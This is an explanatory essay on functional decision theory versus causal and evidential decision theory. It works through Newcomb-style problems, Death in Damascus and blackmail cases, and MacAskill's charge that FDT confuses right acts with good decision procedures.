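# The charge that functional decision theory confuses right acts with good decision procedures

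## Functional decision theory and the difference between a right act and a good procedure

Decision theory studies what it is rational to do when the results of a choice are uncertain, and two theories have long divided the field. According to causal decision theory (CDT), the right act is the one whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), it is the one that, taken as evidence, gives most reason to expect high utility. Functional decision theory (FDT) is a more recent rival to both. Yudkowsky and Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set it out at length in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), and Levinstein and Soares (2020) took it to the Journal of Philosophy in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. According to FDT, an agent should choose the output of her own decision function that would have the best results,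 counting the results everywhere that something computes or predicts that function.

Defenders of FDT argue for it largely on the grounds that agents who follow it end up better off. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill objects that this argument mixes up two questions. He says FDT's defenders are mostly asking which procedure is best for making decisions, whereas CDT and EDT are answers to the question of what makes an act right. If so, a person could keep CDT as the standard for acts and still adopt some other procedure. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (July 2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the wider debate over FDT as an impasse and adds that many people suspect the two camps are attempting different things.

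### Newcomb's problem, plain and transparent

Most of the argument depends on a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only box B ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice and put the million in box B if and only if it forecast that she would take only that box. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the predictor has been right 99 percent of the time. The predictor has now left, and the agent cannot change what is in the boxes. She knows all of this. Dollars stand in for utility.

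| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more whichever prediction was made, so decision theorists say that it dominates. Yet people who one-box nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who two-box nearly always leave with a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* attributes the difficulty to the inferior act's correlation with a good state that it does not cause.

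Yudkowsky and Soares credit Gary Drescher (2006) with a variant in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose the agent sees $1,000 in box A and $1,000,000 in box B. If she takes both boxes, she gets $1,001,000, and if she takes only box B, she gets $1,000,000. Most people who consider the case think she should take both, but by FDT's standard she should take only box B.

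### How the three theories score an option

All three theories rank options by expected utility. To find it, one lists the possible states of the world, multiplies the utility of choosing an option in each state by a probability for that state, and adds up the products. The theories differ only in which probability goes into the sum. MacAskill marks the difference with three operators. With *A* for an option, the *S* for the possible states and *U* for utility, the scores are:

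$$EU_{\text{EDT}}(A) = \sum_i P(S_i \mid A)\, U(A, S_i)$$

$$EU_{\text{CDT}}(A) = \sum_i P(S_i \setminus A)\, U(A, S_i)$$

$$EU_{\text{FDT}}(A) = \sum_i P(S_i \dagger A)\, U(A, S_i)$$

The upright bar in EDT's formula denotes ordinary conditional probability, here the probability of the state given the news that the agent chose *A*. In Newcomb's problem, box B is 99 percent likely to be full given that the agent one-boxes, so one-boxing scores 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. It is 1 percent likely to be full given that the agent two-boxes, so two-boxing scores 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. An agent who follows EDT therefore takes one box.

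CDT's backslash stands for the agent's judgment about what she can causally influence. Philosophers usually read it as a counterfactual about how likely the state would be to come about if she chose *A*. The predictor has already filled box B or left it empty, so the probability *p* that it is full is the same whatever the agent does. One-boxing scores $1,000,000 × *p*, and two-boxing scores $1,000 more, so an agent who follows CDT takes both boxes without needing to estimate *p*.

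The dagger in FDT's formula gives the probability of the state on the stranger supposition that the algorithm the agent is running in this situation outputs *A*. The predictor made her forecast by modeling that algorithm, so if its output had been different, the forecast would almost certainly have been different too, and so would the contents of box B. One-boxing again scores $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

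On these numbers FDT looks like EDT, but the two disagree about the smoking lesion problem, which Brian Skyrms devised in 1980. In the problem's imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer. The two are correlated only because a certain lesion makes people love smoking and, 99 percent of the time, also gives them a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An agent who follows EDT abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An agent who follows CDT smokes, because abstaining would not protect her. The FDT agent also smokes. A tumor does not model her reasoning and act on the result, so she ignores the correlation as merely statistical. She does consider her correlation with a predictor because, as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, there is in effect a "twin" of her decision function inside the predictor's mind.

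FDT differs from both CDT and EDT on the transparent problem. CDT and EDT agents discard the states that their observations rule out. Once such an agent has seen the million, the probability that box B is full is 1 whichever act she chooses, so two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing yields $1,000,000. An FDT agent instead asks what her decision function should output when its input is the sight of two full boxes. She evaluates each answer across all the ways the problem could have unfolded, including those in which she never sees the million.

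- Suppose the output is to one-box. With 99 percent probability the predictor foresees this and fills the box, and the agent gets $1,000,000. With 1 percent probability the predictor errs, and the agent finds box B empty and takes the $1,000 from box A. The total is $990,010.
- Suppose the output is to two-box. With 99 percent probability the predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty, and the agent gets $1,000. With 1 percent probability the predictor errs, and the agent gets $1,001,000. The total is $11,000.

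So the FDT agent, who can see both sums, leaves the thousand behind. Here it matters that *A* means something different in FDT's formula than in CDT's. In CDT's formula, *A* is an act, something the agent's body does at a certain moment, while in FDT's it is an output of a function, which the agent's body may carry out and which the predictor's model also reproduces. MacAskill notes that, strictly speaking, FDT assesses outputs of algorithms, not acts in CDT's sense. In Yudkowsky and Soares's preferred formalization, the options are whole policies, each assigning an action to every possible observation.

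To explain what it means to suppose that "the algorithm's output were different", Yudkowsky and Soares start from two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if that sum came to something else, both displays would change. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. When an FDT agent imagines a different output, she lets everything that subjunctively depends on it change (her own act, the forecast, the money in the box) and holds the rest of the world fixed. But logic fixes a function's output, so she is supposing something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from such suppositions. Their formula takes a map of the dependencies as given, and they describe working out that map from observation as "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. MacAskill uses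 the dagger without granting that its meaning is clear. At least where the predictor works by simulating the agent, though, the verdict that FDT's defenders intend is clear enough for the dispute over acts and procedures to begin.

### The standard for an act and the way to decide

A criterion of rightness is a claim about what makes an act right or rational, whether or not anyone consults it when deciding. A decision procedure is the method an agent uses to make decisions. MacAskill illustrates the difference with chess, where the standard for winning is checkmating the opponent's king. A player who kept only that standard in mind would play badly. She does better with rules such as keeping her queen back early on and valuing a rook above a bishop, even though none of these rules is part of the definition of winning.

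His other example is act utilitarianism, which offers a criterion of rightness by saying that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing. People may do more good by almost never lying, being kind to friends and family, and giving a sustainable amount to effective charities than by calculating totals of wellbeing, so the criterion does not imply that they should make such calculations. MacAskill concludes that learning that utilitarianism is true could make someone worse by utilitarian standards, for instance because other people come to feel that she is using them. He also concludes that a person who had never heard of utilitarianism could, in principle, always act rightly by its standard.

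Moral philosophers drew this distinction long before anyone applied it to FDT. Henry Sidgwick, quoted in Ord (2008), *How to be a consequentialist about everything*, observed that the end that supplies the criterion of rightness need not be the end people consciously aim at. The modern statement of the distinction comes from Bales (1971), *Act-utilitarianism*. Critics had complained that act utilitarianism leads to practical difficulties, or even paradox, when people try to apply it to concrete situations. Bales replied that these complaints fail because they do not clearly separate accounts of "right-making characteristics" from decision-making procedures, and a theory can be correct about what makes acts right even if it is hopeless as a method for choosing them.

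Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, named the two sides subjective and objective consequentialism, terms that moral philosophers still use. Subjective consequentialism is the view that, whenever people face a choice, they should try to work out which act would most promote the good and then try to do it. Objective consequentialism is the view that an act is right if it would in fact most promote the good, however the agent arrived at it. Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" accepts the objective view and for that reason often declines to calculate. In an emergency there may be no time, and a tightrope walker who stops to reflect on the value of concentration will lose concentration. On this account, which ways of deciding to use, and when, is an empirical question. Railton thought that a consequentialist who insisted on one way of deciding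 regardless of its results would be contradicting himself. Ord's doctoral thesis *Beyond action*, to which MacAskill refers readers for these distinctions, traces the same reply back to the classical utilitarians: consequentialism, properly understood, requires the decision procedure that will produce the best outcome, which need not be constant calculation.

### What a theory evaluates

A theory of rightness also needs a kind of thing to evaluate. MacAskill calls this the "evaluative focal point," a term Ord credits to Shelly Kagan. It is usually acts, but one can equally ask which motives, characters, dispositions, sets of rules or decision procedures are good to have.

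A theory evaluates something directly when it judges it by its own results, and indirectly when it judges it by its fit with something else that has good results. MacAskill's example is the rule-consequentialism of the moral philosopher Brad Hooker. In Ord's formulation, rule-consequentialists hold that the best set of rules is the one whose widespread adoption would lead to the best outcome, which evaluates rules directly. They then hold that an act is right if and only if it complies with those rules, which evaluates acts indirectly. Suppose that the best rules forbid breaking promises for small gains, and that breaking a certain promise today would do slightly more good than keeping it. An act-consequentialist must say that keeping the promise is wrong, while a rule-consequentialist can say that it is right even though it does less good.

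This distinction is different from the one between criteria and procedures, but the two can easily be confused because act-consequentialists also favour rules. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists in general should prescribe a way of making decisions in which rules dominate. Act- and rule-consequentialists disagree about whether the rules also determine which acts are right. Railton points out that the two distinctions are independent. One could hold that an act is right when it conforms to the best rules and also hold that people should not deliberate by asking which rules are best. The terminology adds to the confusion, because Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, uses "indirect utilitarianism" for a view like Railton's, which separates criterion from procedure but still judges every act by its own consequences. In MacAskill's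 sense, Railton is a direct theorist about acts.

In Railton's example, Juan and Linda have a commuting marriage and normally meet every other week. One week Linda seems low, and Juan makes an extra trip to see her. Suppose he could have stayed home and sent the fare to a charity that digs wells, and that he knew this would do more good. Suppose also that if he were the kind of man who would have stayed home, he would be less devoted and more cynical, and would do less good over his life as a whole. Railton concludes that Juan has the character he ought to have but that his trip was the wrong act. Robert Adams had described a different view, on which a person has a duty to do whatever the most useful kind of conscience would demand of him. If the most useful conscience would have sent Juan to Linda, then on that view the trip was his duty. Railton and a follower of that view could agree about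 every fact of the case, including which character does the most good, and still disagree about whether the trip was right.

A theorist need not pick a single focal point. Global consequentialists evaluate everything directly, from acts and motives to the climate. Ord counts Derek Parfit, Kagan, Philip Pettit, and Michael Smith among them. MacAskill's suggested "Global CDT" applies this idea to decision theory.

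### Criteria and procedures in decision theory

The names CDT and FDT can each refer to a criterion of rightness or to a decision procedure, and people often talk past each other because they don't specify which they mean. The prefixes R_ and P_ mark the difference. R_CDT says that an act is rational only if, of the acts available, it has the causal effects with the highest expected utility. P_CDT is the procedure that always outputs an act that is right by R_CDT. Likewise, R_FDT says that an act is rational only if it is the output of the agent's decision function that would have the best results, and P_FDT is the procedure that always outputs such an act. The P_ labels specify what a procedure outputs but not how it works, so two people might both run P_CDT, one with a spreadsheet and the other by trained instinct.

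R_CDT can recommend adopting a procedure other than P_CDT, even though P_CDT never outputs an act that is wrong by R_CDT. Adopting a procedure is itself an act with effects, so R_CDT applies to it too. Suppose an agent learns on Monday that a predictor will study her on Tuesday and present her with Newcomb's boxes on Wednesday. On Monday she can make herself a reliable one-boxer. Doing so would *cause* the predictor to forecast one-boxing, and would raise her chance of getting a million dollars from 1 percent to 99 percent, so by R_CDT she should do it. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a CDT agent would eagerly make a binding commitment to one-box if it took effect before the prediction. By Wednesday the contents of the boxes are settled, so the right act by R_CDT is to take both, but the procedure she adopted on Monday has her take one.

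The two verdicts are consistent because they concern different acts on different days. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist may hold that cultivating a disposition to one-box is rational, although one-boxing itself is not. Philosophers call such a criterion self-effacing. In the sense that matters for FDT, this means the criterion implies that agents should sometimes adopt a procedure whose outputs are wrong by that same criterion.

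Self-effacement is familiar from ethics, and Railton gave an extreme example. He imagined an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity to the extent that people fail to reason as Kantians. In that world, consequentialists would have reason to convert to Kantianism, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory. Railton argued that this would not refute the consequentialist criterion, because what makes an ethical theory true is distinct from the conditions under which people ought to accept it.

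## How success is used to argue for functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares say their primary case for FDT is that it performs much better than its rivals in various dilemmas. They think this is clearest in problems where FDT agents do better than both CDT and EDT agents, such as one from Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers her a ride to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal once they arrive, but can detect lies with 99 percent accuracy. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

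An agent who follows CDT can see that, once she is safe in the city, she will have nothing to gain by paying. An agent who follows EDT can see the same, because by then learning that she was $1,000 poorer would only be bad news. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver almost always leaves them to die. An FDT agent would pay, so she can promise honestly and gets her ride.

Many people agree that the rational hitchhiker pays, but most would take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. The two cases have the same structure, since the predictor hands over the million only to someone she expects to give up $1,000 afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing explains the difference. A death in the desert is vivid, and refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust.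 But if people favor paying partly because refusing would be a betrayal, the cases are not quite equivalent for real people, because someone who cares about keeping her word has a reason to pay even under CDT. The comparison needs a hitchhiker who cares only about her life and her money.

### Precommitment, information and utility

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for taking only the million, even when the agent can see that it is there. The argument from precommitment begins with the accepted point that agents who follow CDT or EDT would bind themselves to one-box if they knew about the problem in advance. If it is rational to precommit to something, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. An agent who does this doesn't have to spend resources on binding herself and can cope with problems she could not foresee. They also expect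 a correct decision theory to endorse its own use, whereas CDT advises agents to stop using CDT in future problems of this kind. This reasoning comes naturally to some people. Wolfgang Schwarz reports that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class followed EDT, and that many of the one-boxers agreed, after some discussion, that their reasons applied to transparent boxes as well.

Causal decision theorists can accept the common ground but reject what Yudkowsky and Soares add to it. An agent can change the forecast by binding itself before the forecast is made, but not by acting afterwards as if it had. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Simon Burgess and James Joyce hold that the resulting inconsistency over time is rational.

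The argument from the value of information starts from the widely accepted economic principle that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to leave her worse off. Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* shows how EDT agents violate this principle with a case called "Viewcomb," in which the agent may look inside the opaque box for free before choosing, or pay a fee to choose without looking. An EDT agent knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, she values looking at $101,000 and one-boxing without looking at $900,000, so she will pay up to $799,000 not to look. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents have no reason to avoid looking, because they act as they would have precommitted to act whether or not they have seen the money.

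But this argument counts only against EDT, so anyone choosing between CDT and FDT needs a different reason. A CDT agent looks inside for free and then takes both boxes, as she would have done without looking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites a result of Nielsen (2024) that only CDT respects the value of information.

Yudkowsky and Soares base their case for FDT on the argument from utility, which they say gives their other two arguments their force. A competent predictor can work out that followers of CDT and EDT will take both transparent boxes and that followers of FDT will take one. Followers of CDT and EDT therefore nearly always find box B empty, while followers of FDT nearly always find it full. Yudkowsky and Soares write that one-boxing "may look strange, but it *works*." Because they hold that "utility has primacy," they would plausibly also endorse binding or blindfolding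 oneself if those practices were important for getting more utility.

They illustrate the point with a beloved daughter. They say her parents should be delighted to learn that she follows FDT, whichever of the three theories the parents themselves hold, because FDT's followers do better by their own standards. They suggest it would then be strange if a different theory were the correct account of rationality. They imagine parents hiding decision theory textbooks so that their children don't come to believe the "correct" theory and do worse as a result.

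The passage moves from which theory is good for someone to follow to which theory is correct, and its only support for that step is that it would be strange if the two differed. That does sound strange, but in Railton's world, where a demon punishes people who fail to reason as Kantians, a consequentialist parent would be just as pleased to hear that her daughter had become a Kantian. Her pleasure wouldn't show that Kantianism is correct.

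Yudkowsky had defended the step in a 2008 essay, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. "Rational agents should WIN," he wrote. He proposed to start with the people who leave with the most money, develop a theory of who they are, and use that theory to work out what is reasonable, whereas philosophers start with an idea of the reasonable choice and then ask whether reasonable people get rich. He added that one may envy a person her genes if someone is handing out prizes for genes, but nobody should claim to be more rational than another person while envying her only her choice. His advice was to "Just do the act you envy." He granted that none of this was a knockdown criticism of CDT.

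### The same boxes, compared in two ways

Suppose that the predictor in the transparent-box problem is right 99 percent of the time, and that there are only two kinds of agent. One always takes only box B, even if she sees that it is empty, and the other always takes both boxes.

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes only box B | $1,000,000 (99% of the time) | $0 (1%) | $990,000 |
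| Always takes both boxes | $1,001,000 (1%) | $1,000 (99%) | $11,000 |

FDT's defenders point to the last column, where one-boxers do ninety times as well as two-boxers. Causal decision theorists point to the other two columns, in each of which taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. Both comparisons are correct. The last column compares dispositions, and changing an agent's disposition also changes the prediction and therefore what the boxes probably contain. Each of the other columns compares acts while holding the contents of the boxes fixed.

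The averages also depend on exactly what the predictor forecasts, except for these two kinds of agent, who ignore what they see. In Drescher's version, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full. The best disposition is then to take one box if B is full and both if it is empty, which averages $990,010. In another version, the predictor fills box B if and only if she forecasts that the agent would leave the thousand on seeing B *empty*. The best disposition is then to leave the thousand if B is empty and take both boxes if it is full, which averages 0.99 × $1,001,000, or $990,990. An FDT agent who saw the million in this version would therefore take both boxes.

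If the predictor forecasts what the agent will actually do, some dispositions cause problems for the scenario. Either forecast would come true for an agent who one-boxes only when B is full. Both would be false for an agent who does the reverse, so no predictor could be 99 percent accurate about her.

In a blackmail case, Yudkowsky and Soares favor the policy that does better on average, even when the agent knows it will turn out worse for her. A blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, at a cost to the agent of $1,000,000, unless the agent pays $1,000. The secret incriminates the blackmailer too, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose that she wrongly expects payment from 0.09 percent of the people who would refuse. Someone disposed to pay is always blackmailed and loses $1,000, while someone disposed to refuse loses $900 on average.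 Under FDT, the agent should refuse even after being blackmailed, when she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000. If the error rate were above one in a thousand, the agent should pay.

### Death in Damascus

Levinstein and Soares think intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided to settle anything, so they look for other problems in which CDT's followers do badly and almost everyone would call their choice a mistake. They start with a story in which Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. Death is a perfect predictor and has already decided where to wait. She can stay or go to Aleppo, and she dies if they are in the same city.

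*Cheating Death in Damascus* uses a case adapted from Arif Ahmed. A woman must choose between staying in Damascus and leaving for Aleppo, and Death waits in the city he predicts she will choose. A man offers to sell her, for $1, a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. Her life is worth $1,000 to her. If she lets the coin choose the city, she has an even chance of living, so the purchase is worth $499. Without the coin she will certainly die. Yet if she follows causal decision theory (CDT), she declines, because she treats the probability *q* that Death is in Damascus as fixed while she compares her options. Leaving then scores $1,000 × *q* and staying scores $1,000 × (1 − *q*). One of these is always at least $500, which is more than the $499 she expects from buying the coin.

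Some versions of CDT might escape that verdict, so Levinstein and Soares add a case in which CDT's followers regard the most profitable act as dominated. The agent can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there, she talks with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her, for a net gain of $500.

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
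| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, one of the cities is better than the mountain, so no standard version of CDT permits climbing it. But Death will be in whichever city the agent chooses, so the CDT agent ends up with nothing, while the FDT agent climbs the mountain and gets $500.

EDT gives the same advice as FDT in both cases. To separate the two, Levinstein and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter saying that he sent it if and only if either the rumor is false and she will pay him $1,000, or the rumor is true and she will not pay. An EDT agent pays, because paying is excellent evidence that the house has no termites. FDT and CDT agents refuse, because paying has no effect on whether the termites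 are there.

Only FDT gives the profitable advice in all of these problems, which is a stronger argument for it than any single case. Levinstein and Soares say in a note that FDT, like its rivals, is about which acts to perform, not which algorithm to have. If so, their argument from success has to support a conclusion about acts.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers appealed to success long before FDT. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis recalls one-boxers, by whom he means followers of EDT, taunting two-boxers like him: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? Wells restates the taunt as an inference to the best explanation. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow EDT end up richer on average than those who follow CDT, and the best explanation is supposed to be that EDT's advice is rational and CDT's is not.

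The standard answer comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978), and Lewis and Joyce adopted it. Lewis says there was no million for the two-boxers to take when they chose, because the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational. He prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewarded" irrationality, since the money was in place before anyone acted. The predictor responds to a disposition she detects in advance, and whatever she has detected, taking both boxes still gets the agent $1,000 more than taking one.

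Joyce gives the answer through a two-boxer called Rachel, in a passage that *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* quotes at length. Rachel tells her rich friend Irene that taking the $1,000 was reasonable because it was the most Rachel was ever going to get. She admits that she wishes she were Irene's type, but Joyce says this means she wishes for Irene's options, not that she endorses Irene's choice. Yudkowsky replies that Irene has those options only because the predictor foresaw her choice, so Rachel envies the choice itself. Both descriptions fit the facts, and which is better depends on the question already in dispute, whether the forecast counts as part of Irene's circumstances or as something that goes with her choice.

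Wells supports the standard answer with a parallel. Suppose that an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes, and that blue-eyed people happen to be the ones who one-box. One-boxers get rich, but nobody would infer that one-boxing is wise. Wells still counts average wealth as evidence of rationality when everyone has had the same opportunities. If a fair coin decides whether a box holds a check for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, a person who pays $3,000 for the box will do worse over the years than one who takes it for free, because she chooses badly. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a two-boxer propose equalizing opportunities by comparing how each act would have fared over the long run of boxes that one of the players actually faces. Whichever player's boxes are used, taking both brings $1,000 more each time.

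FDT's defenders agree with Wells about eye color. Levinstein and Soares say that if a predictor based its prediction only on an agent's eye color, an FDT agent would take both boxes. They object that Newcomb's predictor responds to the agent's reasoning instead, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

Lewis did not think the standard answer would convert anyone. He tried to imagine a similar problem for EDT, in which a predictor announces that he will pre-reward whichever choice is irrational by EDT's standard. The story contradicts itself because, once the agent believes the announcement, making that choice would be excellent news about the million, and so would be rational by EDT's standard. A follower of EDT can therefore deny that anyone could set up a problem in which, at the moment of choice, she expects only the irrational act to bring riches. Lewis called the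 result a "standoff." Adam Bales, in *Richness and rationality* (2018), also holds that the taunt does not settle whether CDT is adequate.

If riches show who is rational, followers of EDT are irrational too when the boxes are transparent. Gallow credits Gibbard and Harper with the point that a follower of EDT will take both boxes if she sees the million, and so will nearly always end up poorer than someone who would leave the thousand behind. Gallow's one-boxer answers that people who see different things face different choices, so their winnings are not comparable. Defenders of FDT don't need this answer, because they accept that the person who leaves the thousand behind is the rational one. Gibbard and Harper expected everyone to find that conclusion absurd.

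FDT's defenders do not count every difference in average results against the agents who do worse. Levinstein and Soares discuss Joyce's case of an assassin deciding whether to shoot a despot. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that makes people bolder but also makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80 percent shoot and always miss, an outcome worth −30. Of the rest, 10 percent shoot and always hit, an outcome worth 10. Not shooting is worth 0. Two-thirds of the people who shoot therefore have the lesion, and shooters average about −17.

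Levinstein and Soares specify the case so that the lesion sometimes overrides the agent's reasoning but never changes what FDT recommends. FDT then recommends shooting, because a 20 percent chance of −30 and an 80 percent chance of 10 have an expected value of 2. They concede that agents who shoot may end up worse off on average than agents who do not, but attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. Lewis said much the same about his missing million. Both sides excuse poor results that an agent's decision could not have changed, but they disagree about whether the decision can change a forecast of it.

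## The charge that this argument evaluates the wrong thing

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT from its success, which they measure by "utility achieved." In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill says he agrees with something like the spirit of this measure. But he objects that they use the phrase for several different quantities, none of which shows that FDT is the right account of which acts are rational.

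### What "utility achieved" measures

MacAskill sorts the relevant passages of the FDT paper by what they compare. Most compare kinds of agent. According to the paper, FDT agents get more of what they want out of life, so parents should be glad to have a daughter who is one. Other passages compare average payoffs. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who will face Newcomb's problem and then the smoking lesion problem, and they measure her by what she would get on average if she faced them repeatedly. They say the sort of agent who does best by this measure takes one box and smokes.

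Whether one-boxers or two-boxers do better over repeated trials depends on what is repeated. One-boxers do better if each trial has a fresh forecast, while two-boxers do better if every trial starts from the boxes as they now stand. The passages about utility "in expectation" are similarly ambiguous because, as MacAskill points out, they don't specify when the agent forms the expectation. In the transparent-box problem, an agent can expect more utility from following FDT before the forecast is made, but once she sees that both boxes are full, she can expect more from following CDT.

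In a few places Yudkowsky and Soares discuss how much utility theories tend to achieve in practice, or how well theories do in "fair" problems. In one place they also count utility in worlds other than the actual one, when they describe an FDT agent who refuses to pay a blackmailer although she already has the letter. She chooses the act that goes with the best hypothetical world, even if that means "achieving low utility in the world corresponding to her actual observations." MacAskill doesn't find this measure compelling, and he adds that CDT and EDT could also do well by it, depending on which worlds one may pick. A defender of FDT can restrict the choice by weighting each world by its probability before the agent observed anything, but MacAskill finds it striking that the FDT paper never mentions that rule.

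He concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly looking for the theory that would give an agent the most utility over her lifetime if she ran it. That is a question about decision procedures. If they then call an act right because the best procedure outputs it, they are judging acts indirectly, as rule-consequentialists do.

MacAskill has good grounds in the text for this reading. Yudkowsky and Soares say the agent with the letter should refuse because "it's advantageous to be *the kind* of agent that makes such decisions," and they credit FDT agents with the "optimal predisposition" for any fair dilemma. But they also present FDT's rule as the normative principle for action. MacAskill says he could not tell whether they meant to assess acts, agents, characters, procedures or the outputs of procedures. He works out the consequences of the reading he thinks is most common.

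### Whether FDT and CDT are rivals

Read as a decision procedure, MacAskill writes, FDT "is not playing the same game as CDT or EDT," which their proponents offer as criteria of rightness for acts. He finds it odd that a whole paper compares the three. He is right if FDT is only a procedure. Comparing P_FDT with R_CDT would then be like comparing the chess advice to keep one's queen back with the rule that checkmate wins.

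But the consequence doesn't follow if FDT is an indirect theory of acts, as MacAskill has just described it. Rule-consequentialists are indirect theorists too, and they still disagree with act-consequentialists about whether to keep a particular promise. Similarly, someone who judges acts by their fit with the best procedure will say that an agent who sees the million should leave the thousand behind, while a causal decision theorist will say that she should take it. They disagree about the same act, so Levinstein and Soares, who say explicitly that FDT is about which acts to perform, are entitled to compare it with CDT. But they still need to explain why an act should be right because of the procedure it comes from.

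### Different procedures for different worlds

It also follows that the best procedure depends on what the world is like. If the daughter might have a gene that causes cancer, MacAskill would hope that she follows EDT, but if he knew whether she had the gene and she didn't know, he would hope that she follows CDT. Suppose instead that predictors filled some opaque boxes long ago and are now dead. He would hope that she follows EDT or FDT if he didn't know what was in the boxes, and CDT if he knew and she didn't. In a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake, he would want her to follow any other procedure.

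The example of the gene is the weakest of these. A reader objected in a comment on the *Critique* that the daughter either has the gene or lacks it, and no theory she adopts later will change that. MacAskill could reply that he was talking about what to hope for, and that Yudkowsky and Soares had themselves asked what would be great news to hear. Her following EDT would be good news if people with the gene seldom adopted it, but the smoking lesion problem doesn't include that assumption. The lesion makes people love smoking. If it doesn't affect which decision theory they follow, followers of EDT have it as often as everyone else, and abstaining only loses them a pleasure worth $1,000.

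The dead predictors are a better example. A father who learns that his daughter is a one-boxer is pleased because her box is probably full. It doesn't follow that he should bring her up to be one. The predictor made the forecast before she was born, so on a causal view he would only be costing her $1,000. As Yudkowsky and Soares remark, parents of any persuasion may be delighted to *hear* that their daughter follows FDT. But their other remark is about hiding the decision theory textbooks from her, which is an act, and a causal decision theorist will judge it by its effects. Hiding them helps her if the predictor has yet to make a forecast and costs her money if the predictor is dead. So anyone who ranks procedures by how well they do must first decide whether to rank them by what adopting them would cause or by what it would indicate, which is the dispute between CDT and EDT applied to procedures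 instead of acts.

MacAskill also says that none of the three theories is the best procedure for a human being, because no brain could carry out their calculations from moment to moment. He is glad to use rough heuristics instead. Abram Demski, who researches theories related to FDT and commented on the *Critique* at length, answered that one can evaluate just the output of an algorithm given certain inputs, rather than a whole procedure. The limits of a brain don't obviously affect which response to a single situation would be best. This answer addresses the point about heuristics, but it also gives up the idea that FDT is advice about what procedure to run in one's head.

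### The engineer's question and the chooser's

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) had already separated two questions about success. Schwarz had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. The editors rejected the paper, and he published his objections on his blog.

Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim is certain that nothing like this will happen to him again, so paying won't encourage anyone. According to FDT, the victim should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, because the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He admits that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its verdict from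 neutral premises.

Schwarz then asks in what sense FDT agents do better. One way to judge is to compare people who face the same choice. Once the blackmailer's demand has arrived, the man who pays loses a dollar, while the man who refuses is ruined. With transparent boxes, the CDT agent likewise comes away $1,000 ahead, whatever the second box holds. The other way is to count how people's dispositions affect the choices they face, which helps FDT agents because blackmailers tend to leave them alone. Schwarz thinks it makes sense to count this, but the question then becomes which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent to maximize its lifetime utility. That is different from the question of what a man should do once he has received the demand.

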